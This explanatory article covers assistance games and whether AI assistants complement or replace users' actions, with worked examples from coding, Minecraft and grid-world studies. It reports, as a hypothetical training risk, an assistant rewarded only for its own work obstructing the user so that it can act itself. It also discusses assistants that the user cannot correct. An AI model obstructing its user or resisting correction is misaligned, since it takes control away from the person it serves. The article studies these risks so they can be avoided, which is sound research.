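# When AI assistants should support a user's actions and when they should replace them

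## What is the difference between supporting a user's actions and replacing them?

An AI assistant is a program that acts or makes suggestions on a person's behalf. Many assistants now work in the same code file, document or game world as their users. There, an assistant can replace part of the user's work by doing what the user would otherwise have done, and can also support the user by doing something else that makes the user's own actions more valuable. Computer scientists and economists have both described this difference, using terms that only partly overlap. It matters for how developers train assistants and for what people gain from using them.

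Suppose a programmer is writing a function that removes duplicate customers from a mailing list. She types the first line, and the assistant in her code editor suggests the next twenty. Nineteen of them are what she would have written. The other treats two customers as the same person if they share an e-mail address, but in her data married couples often share one. She accepts the block, notices an hour later that customers are missing, and has to read through all twenty lines to find the fault. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pattern in which the user accepts a large block of code and then spends time repairing the one part that is based on a wrong assumption. If the suggestion had stopped after the lines that open the file and loop over the customers, it would have saved her most of the typing and let her decide what counts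 as a duplicate.

### The setting

The programmer and the assistant both change the same text, so the file is a shared environment, meaning a setting whose state both parties can alter. In Ellis and colleagues' model, the state is the program text so far, and the assistant acts by proposing text to add. The user accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. Unless she has finished, she then types something of her own.

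Other researchers have studied the same arrangement outside coding. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the block-building game Minecraft in which a person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Both can move, place blocks and break blocks, but only the person can see the plan. In an earlier test from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), a user clicks through folders to reach the one where she wants to open or save a file, and the assistant offers shortcuts without being told which folder she wants.

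The formal model of such situations is the assistance game, in which a user and an assistant share one goal and act in one environment, but only the user knows the goal at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues write H for the human and R (originally for "robot") for the assistant.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a code editor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $S$ | the possible states | every text the file could hold |
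| $A^H$ | the user's actions | typing, deleting, accepting, rejecting |
| $A^R$ | the assistant's actions | suggesting text, or doing nothing |
| $\theta$, from a set $\Theta$ | the goal, which only the user can observe | for instance, the tests the finished program should pass |
| $p(s_1, \theta)$ | how likely each starting state and goal are | the files people open and what they tend to want |
| $p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | how the text changes after a suggestion and a reply |
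| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the shared reward for one step, given the goal | progress towards passing the tests |
| $\gamma$, between 0 and 1 | the discount factor; below 1, later rewards count for less | a working program now beats one next week |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The user's policy $\pi_H$ may depend on the state and on $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ may depend only on what has happened so far, because the assistant cannot observe $\theta$ and has to infer it from the user's behaviour. Write $r_t$ for the shared reward $R$ that the two parties earn at step $t$, and $T$ for the number of steps. The two policies together then produce a joint expected return:

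$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

$J$ is the shared reward added up over all $T$ steps, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor, and averaged over the goals the user might have and the chance events along the way. It is the formal measure of joint performance, meaning how well the user and assistant together reach the user's goal. If the user's way of acting is fixed, the assistant policy with the highest $J$ is the best response. The formula does not reward the assistant for doing the work itself or for leaving it to the user.

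Whether the user's effort counts depends on how the researcher defines $R$. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns one point whoever places it, and Laidlaw and colleagues report the number of user actions separately. Fern and colleagues let each action have its own reward or penalty, so an assistant can increase the total reward by sparing the user heavily penalised steps.

Two works introduced the model. Fern and colleagues called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process, after the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. User and assistant take turns, and the assistant can usually choose to do nothing (a "noop"). Fern and colleagues treated the user's policy as fixed, and it need not be a good one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated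 the user as a second player whose behaviour is also open to choice. The user then has a reason to teach, and may accept a worse result from one action because it tells the assistant more about what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses a turn-taking version of the model, in which the assistant sees the user's move before making its own.

### Autocomplete, chat assistants and agents

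Programmers use three kinds of AI assistant. Autocomplete continues the user's text from the cursor. A chat assistant answers requests, such as a question about an error message. An agent carries out many steps by itself. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop, with access to tools, that aims to complete a given goal. The tools let it run commands and test suites and respond to the results. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) stresses that an agent can use its tools to gather the information it needs, whereas with older coding assistants the editor determines beforehand which parts of the project to send to the model. Some agents ask permission before a sensitive step, and some let the user interrupt and add guidance.

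*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared coding products as they stood in spring 2025. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and three similar tools offered autocomplete and chat. OpenHands, Devin, Claude Code and two others had no autocomplete but could edit several files and act on their own. It describes the first group as coding with the developer and the second as coding for the developer.

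Whether an assistant supports or replaces a user's actions depends on more than the form of the tool. Laidlaw and colleagues come close to equating working "with" a user with support and working "for" a user with replacement when they write that an assistant's actions should complement the user's "rather than merely predicting or replacing them", and offer autocomplete as their example of a tool that falls short. Autocomplete did take over a decision in the mailing-list case, where it suggested twenty lines. But an agent that runs the tests after each of the programmer's own edits takes over no decision, and it shows her sooner whether the edit worked. A definition that sorts such cases has to refer to actions rather than products.

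### Complements and substitutes

An assistant's action complements a user's action if it is worth more when the user also acts, and substitutes for it if it is worth less. "Worth" here means the change in joint performance by the end of the task, so an hour of later repairs is subtracted from the value of a suggestion that first looked good. The idea comes from economics. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, uses Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's definition, in which two things are complementary when doing more of one raises the returns from doing more of the other.

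To check the definition, we need to know the value when neither party acts, when only the user acts, when only the assistant acts, and when both act. Here is a pair of complements.

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant acts | The assistant adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| User acts | 4 | 8 | 4 |

And here is a pair of substitutes.

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant acts | The assistant adds |
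| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User does nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| User acts | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The difference can be measured by taking the value when both act, subtracting the value of each acting alone, and adding back the value when neither acts. The result is 8 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 for the complements and 5 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −3 for the substitutes. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008), a work on combining several criteria into one judgement, uses the same test, with the terms positive and negative interaction. The measure is symmetrical, so if the user's action makes the assistant's action worth more, the assistant's action also makes the user's worth more, by the same amount. In the table of complements, the user's action adds 4 when the assistant does nothing and 7 when it acts, which is again a gain of 3.

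With more than two actions in play, the sign can depend on what else someone has already done. A unit test may add nothing to a bug fix until the program compiles. The same 2008 work handles this with an index that averages the interaction between $i$ and $j$ over every set $K$ of the other $n-2$ elements:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{K} \frac{(n-|K|-2)!\,|K|!}{(n-1)!}\left[\mu(K \cup \{i,j\}) - \mu(K \cup \{i\}) - \mu(K \cup \{j\}) + \mu(K)\right]$$

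Here $\mu$ is the value of a set of elements. With only two elements, $K$ is empty, the weight is 1, and the formula reduces to the sum above.

A positive interaction does not guarantee a better result. Suppose the outcome is worth 0 if neither acts, 4 if the user acts alone, 9 if the assistant acts alone and 10 if both act. The interaction is −3, so the assistant is a substitute, yet it achieves 9 alone, more than the 8 that the complements achieve together. The user's effort can further strengthen the case for replacement. Suppose that effort subtracts 3 points in either earlier table whenever the user acts. The complements then yield 1 for the user alone, 1 for the assistant alone and 5 for both, so both should act. The substitutes yield 1, 4 and 2, so the user should leave the work to the assistant. The interactions are still 3 and −3, because the user's effort subtracts the same amount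 whether or not the assistant also acts.

Fern and colleagues also studied a restricted model in which the assistant can only complement the user's actions. Each user action has a matching helper action. If the assistant performs the helper action and the user then takes the matching action, the pair earns a bonus of 1. If the user does something else, the helper action earns no bonus and does no harm.

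### Four hard cases

An assistant that finishes boilerplate, the routine code that many programs share, can replace one of the user's actions and support another. The mailing list example shows this if a working function is worth 10 and anything less is worth 0. The assistant replaces the user's own writing of the routine lines. If she will add the comparison of customers in any case, the value is 0 when neither of them writes the lines, 10 when either does, and still 10 when both do, so the interaction is −10. But the assistant supports her choice of when two customers count as the same person. The routine lines and that choice are each worth 0 alone and 10 together, so the interaction is +10.

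So the same lines from the same assistant are a perfect substitute for the user's typing and a perfect complement to her choice. A claim that an assistant complements or replaces its user is unclear until it specifies the user's action and the level at which it is described, such as a keystroke, a step like writing a loop, or a decision. Ellis and colleagues use this difference in levels to train an assistant that writes the predictable text and stops where the user has a real choice to make. Their aim is to raise her empowerment, a measure of how much her own actions influence what happens next. *AssistanceZero* contrasts predicting with complementing too sharply, because this assistant complements the user's choices while predicting what she would have typed, just as autocomplete does. Prediction replaces her keystrokes, but it replaces her decisions only if it continues past the point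 where she has a real choice.

In their Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues show an assistant that watches the user outline a foundation and then digs it out. Suppose the foundation is 8 by 6 blocks, with 24 blocks along the edge and 24 inside. Each correct removal earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The user earns 24 points by removing the edge, and the assistant adds 24 by clearing the inside. Without the outline, the assistant would have to guess where to dig, and if half its removals were wrong, it would add nothing on average. Digging is therefore a step that complements outlining, but it also substitutes for the user's work on single blocks, since the user no longer needs to remove any block that the assistant has removed.

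The size of the complementarity also depends on how well the assistant guesses, so a better model can reduce or even end it. If nine out of ten unguided removals are right, the assistant earns about 19 points with no outline to follow, and the outline adds only about 5 points to the value of its digging. That accuracy is plausible because Laidlaw and colleagues name digging a foundation as help that requires very little knowledge of the goal. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on humans, engines and language models, similarly notes that a human contribution that complements the machine at one technological stage may become redundant, or even harmful, at another.

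Users and assistants can correct each other. In another scene from the Minecraft study, the assistant builds the walls too high, the user breaks one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant responds by removing the rest. Breaking that block earns one point by itself, but one point for every surplus block once the assistant responds, so the response strongly complements the user's action. When the assistant corrects a variable name the user has mistyped, it replaces her proofreading but complements her typing, because the correction is worth something only because she typed the line.

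Suppose a user's edit would lower the value by 2 and the assistant undoes it. The user alone produces −2 and the other three values are 0, so the interaction is 0 − (−2) − 0 + 0 = 2. The assistant's action counts as a complement even though it erased what the user did, because the definition measures value by the user's goal and does not account for who had control. If the edit was deliberate and worth +2, undoing it gives an interaction of −2. The assistant cannot observe $\theta$, so it cannot be certain which case it is in.

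Completing a whole task on request is the clearest case of replacement, but even then the agent doesn't replace the request itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a search box to a website, and the agent writes all the code. The agent replaces her keystrokes, her steps and most of the smaller decisions. It complements her request, because the request alone changes no code and the agent needs it to know which feature she wants. When only the user knows the goal, any useful assistant that relies on her for it complements the act of communicating it. Saying that an agent "complements" people is therefore almost uninformative if the request is the only action it complements. This is not an objection to the agent, since a user who has no view on how the search box works inside loses nothing she values by handing over those decisions.

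### Other uses of the word

Research on decision-making applies "complementary" to information. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much a signal could add to the information someone's decisions already reflect. They take the best payoff attainable from the decisions and the signal together, and subtract the best payoff attainable from the decisions alone. In one of their examples, a person decides whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is −50 for carrying it on a dry day, −100 for getting caught in the rain without it, and 0 otherwise. If the probability of rain is one half, the best choice without further information is to take the umbrella, for an average payoff of −25. A perfect forecast raises that average to 0 for someone with nothing else to go on, a gain of 25, but adds nothing for someone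 whose choices already track the weather perfectly. The measure gives the gain available to an ideal reasoner, which may be more than a real person would achieve.

A signal that is complementary in that sense can still be a substitute in the sense of the two tables, because it can add something while adding less than it would have added alone. The theory of informational complements uses the stricter test, which requires a signal to add more than it would have alone. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example in which two experts each see one random bit, and the quantity to estimate is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Either bit alone is worthless, but together they give the answer. If the experts instead see the same bit, and that bit is the answer, the second report adds nothing to the first. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes a pair of signals that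 are weak substitutes under one scheme of payoffs and weak complements under another, so the classification depends on the task, much as it depends on the level of description for actions. These examples concern combining information, whereas supporting a user's actions concerns combining actions. The assistant that digs the foundation has no information that the user lacks. In an assistance game, the user has the private knowledge, and the assistant contributes labour where it is needed.

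Complementary team performance means that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone, so it is a comparison of levels. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it for predictions as a team error smaller than either separate error. Both of the value tables above meet the equivalent condition, since 8 exceeds 4 and 1, and 5 exceeds 4. A substitute can deliver complementary team performance. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* warns about a weaker result that often goes by the same name, in which a person improves with AI help but the AI alone might have done better still.

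In debates about the labour market, the words refer to jobs, wages and whole categories of work. Economists measure how easily technology can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is a parameter in a standard formula that combines technology $A$ and human skill $H$ into output. With equal weights, the formula is $(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses $\rho = -1$ ($\sigma = 1/2$) for strong complementarity and $\rho = 0.8$ ($\sigma = 5$) for high substitutability. When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Removing either input reduces output to 0 when $\sigma = 1/2$, but only to about 0.42 when $\sigma = 5$. The interaction, which is the output from both inputs together minus the output from each alone, is therefore 1 when $\sigma = 1/2$ and about 1 − 0.42 − 0.42 = 0.16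 when $\sigma = 5$. Both are positive, so inputs that a labour economist would call easy to substitute can still pass the test for complements. Similarly, an assistant could complement every programmer who uses it while their employer hires fewer of them.

Business writing defines complementarity even more loosely. Legge (2025), in an explainer for Stanford's business school, uses "AI complementarity" to mean that AI tools can and should enhance human capacity. The example is a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of more than 5,000 customer support workers, whose software suggested replies while they chatted with customers. They resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour, and the novice and low-skilled workers among them improved by 34 per cent. The larger gain among less skilled workers is evidence against complementarity as defined here. If the tool also adds more for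 them in the number of issues resolved, it is a substitute for skill, though it may well be a good one.

### Automation tools and collaboration tools

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025), an essay by an MIT economist and a Google executive, applies the distinction to tools rather than jobs. Automation tools, such as cash machines, dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, are closed systems that work without oversight and replace human expertise in one function. Collaboration tools, such as chain saws, word processors and stethoscopes, multiply what a skilled person can do. The four-number test sorts these examples the same way, since a stethoscope is useless without someone who can interpret the sounds, while a dishwasher is most useful when nobody has already washed the dishes.

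Autor and Manyika hold that one product can both automate and collaborate. A car's gearbox automates, for example, while its safety systems help the driver watch the blind spots. But they also hold that AI cannot do both at the same time in the same task. The boilerplate case seems to contradict this, since the assistant replaces typing and supports design at the same time. Their claim still holds if "the same task" means the same user action at the same level of description.

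Autor and Manyika argue for collaboration where full automation is out of reach and a person has to stand by in case it fails. They don't think collaboration is better in itself, and write that it would be absurd to collaborate with a gearbox or to steer an office lift from floor to floor. Their examples come from aviation. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched itself off as designed, and the startled crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. A heads-up display instead keeps the pilot flying, and projects the plane's direction, pitch, power and airspeed into the pilot's line of sight as a single symbol. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Autor and Manyika report that airlines see fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic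 landing. This evidence is airlines' experience cited in a magazine essay, so it carries less weight than a controlled comparison would.

They conclude that an automation tool has to work almost flawlessly almost all the time, whereas a collaboration tool can be useful even if it performs well below that standard. The table of substitutes, which sets the user's effort at 3 points, gives one reason. Without supervision, the assistant yields 4 points. If the user has to watch it throughout, which takes the same effort and doesn't improve the result, the yield drops to 1, the same as if she had done the work herself.

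## Why can joint performance favour an assistant that does not copy its user?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that solving an assistance game produces an assistant whose actions complement the user's, so that the two achieve the best joint performance. Their argument depends on four premises from the game's definition: both parties can act, they share a goal, only the user knows that goal, and success is measured by the joint result, regardless of how closely the assistant's actions resemble the user's.

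An assistant trained by imitation scores well when it gives a high probability to whatever the user did next, whether that action was useful or a mistake. The best response scores well only if the pair gets closer to the goal. The two measures can favour the same behaviour when the first premise fails. If an expert is absent and a machine works in her place, it is sensible for the machine to do what she would have done, although she would already be doing those things herself if she were present. Engineers train robots from demonstrations in this way.

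Joint performance measures what the user and assistant achieve together, so duplicated work adds nothing to it. In a building task, for example, the assistant cannot place a block where the user has already put one. The two can also finish more in the same time if they work on different parts of the task. And since only the user knows the goal and her actions are evidence of it, the assistant may do better to watch her before acting.

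### Two cells

Suppose two cells of a building need blocks, and the user and the assistant each have time for one action. As in the Minecraft game, a correct block scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1. The user is certain to fill the first cell correctly. If the assistant waits, or copies her by aiming the same block at the same cell, the pair scores 1. If it instead fills the second cell with a block that is correct with probability $p$, the pair's expected score is $1 + p - (1 - p) = 2p$.

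| The assistant | Joint score if p = 0.8 | Joint score if p = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| copies the user | 1 | 1 |
| waits | 1 | 1 |
| fills the second cell | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Filling the second cell is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is above one half, so an assistant that knows too little about the goal does better to do nothing.

The second block is not yet a complement under the four-number test, because it adds $2p - 1$ whether or not the user fills the first cell, so the interaction is zero. It becomes a complement if her block helps the assistant choose. Suppose the assistant guesses right with probability 0.4 before seeing anything and 0.8 after seeing what she put in the first cell. The user alone then scores 1, the assistant alone scores −0.2, and the two together score 1.6. The interaction is 1.6 − 1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8, all of which comes from the information her block gives the assistant.

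The example also assumes that the user does not react to what the assistant does. If she had time to react, the assistant could fill the first cell in her place, provided it knew which block belonged there, and she could move on to the second, where the assistant was unsure. The pair would then score 2 whatever the value of $p$.

So Laidlaw and colleagues' claim is too strong if "complement" has its strict meaning. Whether the actions in a best response are complements, substitutes or neither depends on the task. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) illustrate this in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. They trained pairs of small neural networks to collect objects on a 5 by 5 grid, with one network playing the user and the other the assistant. The grid held ten objects of two kinds, and only the simulated user knew which kind was wanted. Over ten steps, the pair gained a point for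 each wanted object it collected and lost a point for each unwanted one. For comparison, Woodward and colleagues also trained an assistant that knew which kind was wanted.

The simulated user scored 4.0 alone. With the informed assistant, the pair scored 4.9, of which the user collected 2.5 and the assistant 2.4. In another version of the task, the informed assistant scored 4.0 while the user stood still, so the interaction is roughly 4.9 − 4.0 − 4.0 + 0 = −3.1. The two were therefore strong substitutes, even though they divided the work almost evenly. Either could nearly finish the job alone, but a second worker still helped most by going to different objects.

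The ordinary assistant, which had to work out from the user's movements which kind of object the user wanted, contributed 1.3 points to a joint score of 4.6. Woodward and colleagues then removed its memory of earlier steps. The user's earlier actions were its only source of information about the goal. Without that memory, the assistant still moved about the grid 80 per cent of the time but never collected an object, and the pair did no better than the user alone.

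### Planning when the goal is unknown

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020), which Laidlaw and colleagues credit for the result, makes this precise by showing that finding the best response to a fixed user policy is the same problem as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is the standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters. Here, the user becomes part of the environment, and her goal $\theta$ becomes the hidden part of the state.

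The assistant keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible goal. When the user takes action $a^H$ in state $s$, the assistant updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

The assistant reweights each goal by how likely that goal made the user's action, then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward under the updated probabilities. This update requires $\pi_H$, a prediction of what the user would do for each goal. The assistant uses the prediction to infer her goal, whereas an imitator would output it as its own next action.

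An assistant that plans over beliefs can also gain by waiting. Suppose its guess at the second cell is right with probability 0.6 now and will be right with probability 0.9 after the user's next move. Filling the cell now adds 0.2 on average. Filling it one step later adds 0.8, or 0.72 with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is better unless the assistant will no longer be able to fill the cell by then.

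An assistant can do useful work while it waits to learn the user's goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) examines an extreme case, in which the assistant can learn nothing about the goal until a set time and then learns it completely. Until then, the best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue each goal the user might have. A coding assistant in that position could write the parts that every version of the program needs and postpone a database change that would be hard to undo.

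This approach requires a lot of computation because the assistant has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Exact planning of this kind is feasible only for small problems. In the Minecraft game, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, Laidlaw and colleagues could only approximate it.

### Users who are mistaken or change their minds

In the model, the user knows $\theta$. If she is wrong about what would serve her, the assistant will infer her mistake and help her carry it out. Suppose there are two kinds of block, the user's opinion about the second cell is right 70 per cent of the time, and the assistant guesses her opinion correctly 80 per cent of the time. The assistant then places the right block with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and filling the cell adds 0.24, rather than the 0.6 it would add if her opinion were always right.

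Many users find out what they want by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated such users choosing repeatedly among options and learning from experience how good each one was. An assistant with a correct model of how the user was learning improved results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed the user already knew the best option and strayed from it only by random error could leave her worse off than no assistance, because it treated her experiments as evidence of her preferences.

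A change of goal causes trouble for a similar reason, because the standard game fixes $\theta$ at the start. Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure of the user's old goal when she switches to a new one, and each of her actions is now three times as likely under the new goal as under the old. If the assistant's model assumes that her goal cannot change, she must take five such actions before it rates the new goal as more probable. Until then, it keeps working towards the old one. An assistant that waits and copies would do less damage, since its actions follow hers.

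### Assistants with a poor human model

The quality of the belief update depends on how accurately the assistant models people's actions. In the two-cell example, an assistant that believes $p$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.4 will fill the second cell and bring the joint score down to 0.8, lower than if it had copied the user. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) cites earlier findings that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to directly harmful behaviour, and proposes training assistants to increase the user's empowerment, which does not require inferring a reward.

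Woodward and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people, which let them measure how much a poor model of the user lowers the score. Ten participants each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with it and 3.8 alone, while the assistant and its original network partner had averaged 4.6. The assistant settled on the wrong kind of fruit in 12 per cent of its games with people. In the remaining games, people and assistant scored 4.7, which was not significantly different from the network pair's score. The assistant could therefore share the work with a person once it had identified the goal, and it lost points by misreading people's movements. Networks that train together develop habits particular to that pair. In another of Woodward and colleagues' tasks, both networks always set off in the same direction, but that direction differed from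 one training run to the next.

This test is small, with only two possible goals and ten participants, but it identifies the weakness. It would matter more in tasks where a wrong inference is harder to notice than a lemon in place of a plum.

### When one party can do what the other cannot

The first premise, that both the assistant and the user can act, does not mean they can do the same things. If they cannot, copying may be impossible and complementing the user's actions may be the only way to help. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021) describes a helper trained to decide only whether to open a shortcut for another program that was trying to reach a goal. The helper was penalised for opening the shortcut and earned its reward only when the other program succeeded. Opening it helped only if the other program used it, so the helper's action complemented the other program's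 actions by design. The helper still had to judge from part of the other program's path whether the shortcut would be useful.

In the opposite case, the assistant can do everything the user can and knows what she wants. Woodward and colleagues created this case by giving the assistant the goal and deducting 0.4 points for every move the simulated user made. The best response was then for the assistant to replace the user completely, and it collected all 4.0 points. The same four premises held, except that the goal was no longer secret. Knowing the goal was not enough to cause this, since the same kind of assistant shared the work equally when the user's moves carried no penalty. Two workers collect more in ten steps than one does, and the user dropped out only when her moves lost more points than they gained.

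When the assistant had to learn the goal and the penalty for a user's move was 0.4, the pair scored 3.6 points, of which 3.2 came from the assistant's collecting. The user alone scored 1.2. With the assistant, she made only enough moves to show what she wanted, and sometimes none, because the assistant could also infer the goal from her standing still. The assistant complements her communication of the goal and replaces nearly all her other work, as an agent does when a user hands it a whole task.

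### An assistant that counts only its own work

The second premise, a shared goal, can fail if the assistant is rewarded in training only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to train their Minecraft assistant on the joint reward with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions followed by high reward. The joint reward was a noisy signal, since much of it depended on what the simulated user happened to do. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, and it learned to build little or nothing. To reduce the noise, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. It became slightly more active but was still barely helpful.

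They warn that this shortcut no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the user from acting so that it can act instead. In the two-cell example, suppose each party has time to fill both cells, and the assistant is sure of the first block and has a 0.8 probability of being right about the second. Under the joint reward, it should fill the first cell and leave the second to the user, for a score of 2. Under the own-work reward, that plan earns it only 1. If it can keep the user away from the second cell and fill that too, its expected reward rises to 1.6, but the expected joint score drops from 2 to 1.6.

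Laidlaw and colleagues present this as a risk and do not report that their assistant obstructed anyone. But the incentive is real, and it could arise wherever a developer scores an assistant by how much work it completes. A shared reward removes the incentive, because the assistant gains nothing by taking a point that the user would have earned anyway.

### How close to the best can a pair get?

None of this guarantees that a user and an assistant will find the best way of working together. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version of the game with $T$ separate rounds. In each round, the user learns her preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between what the pair earned and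 a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds:

$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_R^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

Regret is measured against the best pair, so an assistant can have high regret even if it responds perfectly to a user with poor habits.

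Searching directly for the best pair of user and assistant policies is impractical. With ten possible preferences and five actions each, there are $5^{10} \times 5^{5}$ pairs, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The menu fixes the assistant's response to each action the user might take, and the user picks the entry that best suits her preference in that round. Adding an entry helps less when the menu is already long, because the new entry is more likely to serve a preference that another entry already serves. This property is called submodularity, and efficient methods exist for problems that have it. Copying is just one possible menu, in which the assistant repeats whatever action the user takes, and it will be a poor one if different preferences call for different kinds of help.

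Their algorithms guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's reward, less a loss per round that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A pair may do better in a particular task. In the general version, the loss roughly halves with every sixteenfold increase in the number of rounds. If the user and assistant agree beforehand on a code by which her actions can announce a change of plan, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. This limit holds even if one planner chooses both parties' policies, so better communication would not remove it.

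The guarantee holds only if the user knows her preference in every round and follows a particular learning algorithm, which works out good policies for both parties and rarely changes them. Her preferences may vary from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant has done. The assistant must also see the reward after each round, which amounts to honest feedback on everything it does. Real users meet few of these conditions, so the result is better evidence of what a well-designed pair could achieve than of what people will experience.

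### When the user acts in order to be understood

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes a different kind of user, who chooses her actions knowing how the assistant will interpret them. Its example is a block-building task with two possible shapes. Two blocks are already in place, and the user and the assistant will each add one. The wide shape needs two blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order. As before, a correct block scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1.

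Consider first a literal assistant, which assumes that the user acts as if she were alone. A user who wants the wide shape always starts at the side, and one who wants the tall shape starts there half the time. If the assistant's initial belief in the wide shape is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

With $b = 0.2$ this comes to one third, so the assistant still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. A user who wants the wide shape cannot stop it. Starting on top would only convince the assistant that she wants the tall one. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the assistant is incorrigible for that step, meaning that the user cannot correct it, even by taking greater care.

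A pragmatic assistant assumes instead that she is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear, and lost nothing, by starting on top, so after a single block at the side the assistant can be certain that she wants the wide shape. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that in games where every goal has a distinct signal like this, and the user loses nothing by signalling, one round of this reasoning gives a pair of policies that no other pair can beat. Computing them is about as easy as planning with a known goal.

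The proof assumes that the user is close to perfectly rational and that the assistant starts with the right list of goals. The first condition is demanding, because if the user expects the assistant to almost always act on its best guess, the two ways of starting the tall shape look nearly equally good to her. Only a nearly flawless reasoner would reliably choose the one that better reveals her goal. An ordinary user might not think of her first block as a message. If the belief $b = 0.2$ reflects how often users want each shape, the expected joint scores are as follows.

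| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| User acts to be understood | 1.6 | 2 |

The pragmatic assistant does worse with a user who acts as if alone, because it builds the wide shape even when the user wants the tall one but starts it at the side. Critics have previously objected that pragmatic assistants are sensitive to assumptions about the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that the pragmatic reading, whether or not it is accurate, makes the assistant more responsive and so gives the user more control over the outcome. That is a good reason to prefer it if users can learn the convention, as they learn that a double click opens a file. The paper tests this only in calculations on the block example, with no human participants, so it is still unknown whether people would learn the convention.

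## What have experiments in games and shared workspaces found?

The calculations so far have involved two possible shapes or two kinds of fruit. Laidlaw and colleagues built the Minecraft game, which has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, to test whether an algorithm could solve an assistance game that large and whether the resulting assistant would help real people.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

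The houses come from an earlier project whose participants could build any house they liked in Minecraft. Some houses served for training and others for testing, so the assistant never met a test house in practice. Each of the 1,100 locations in the grid holds one of ten block types, counting air. A player has over 20,000 conceivable actions at each step, although most of them are impossible at any given moment, and a game can last 1,500 steps. The reward for one step is the progress that the two parties make between them:

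$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $d(s, \theta)$ is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current building $s$ into the goal $\theta$, and $s'$ is the building after both parties have acted.

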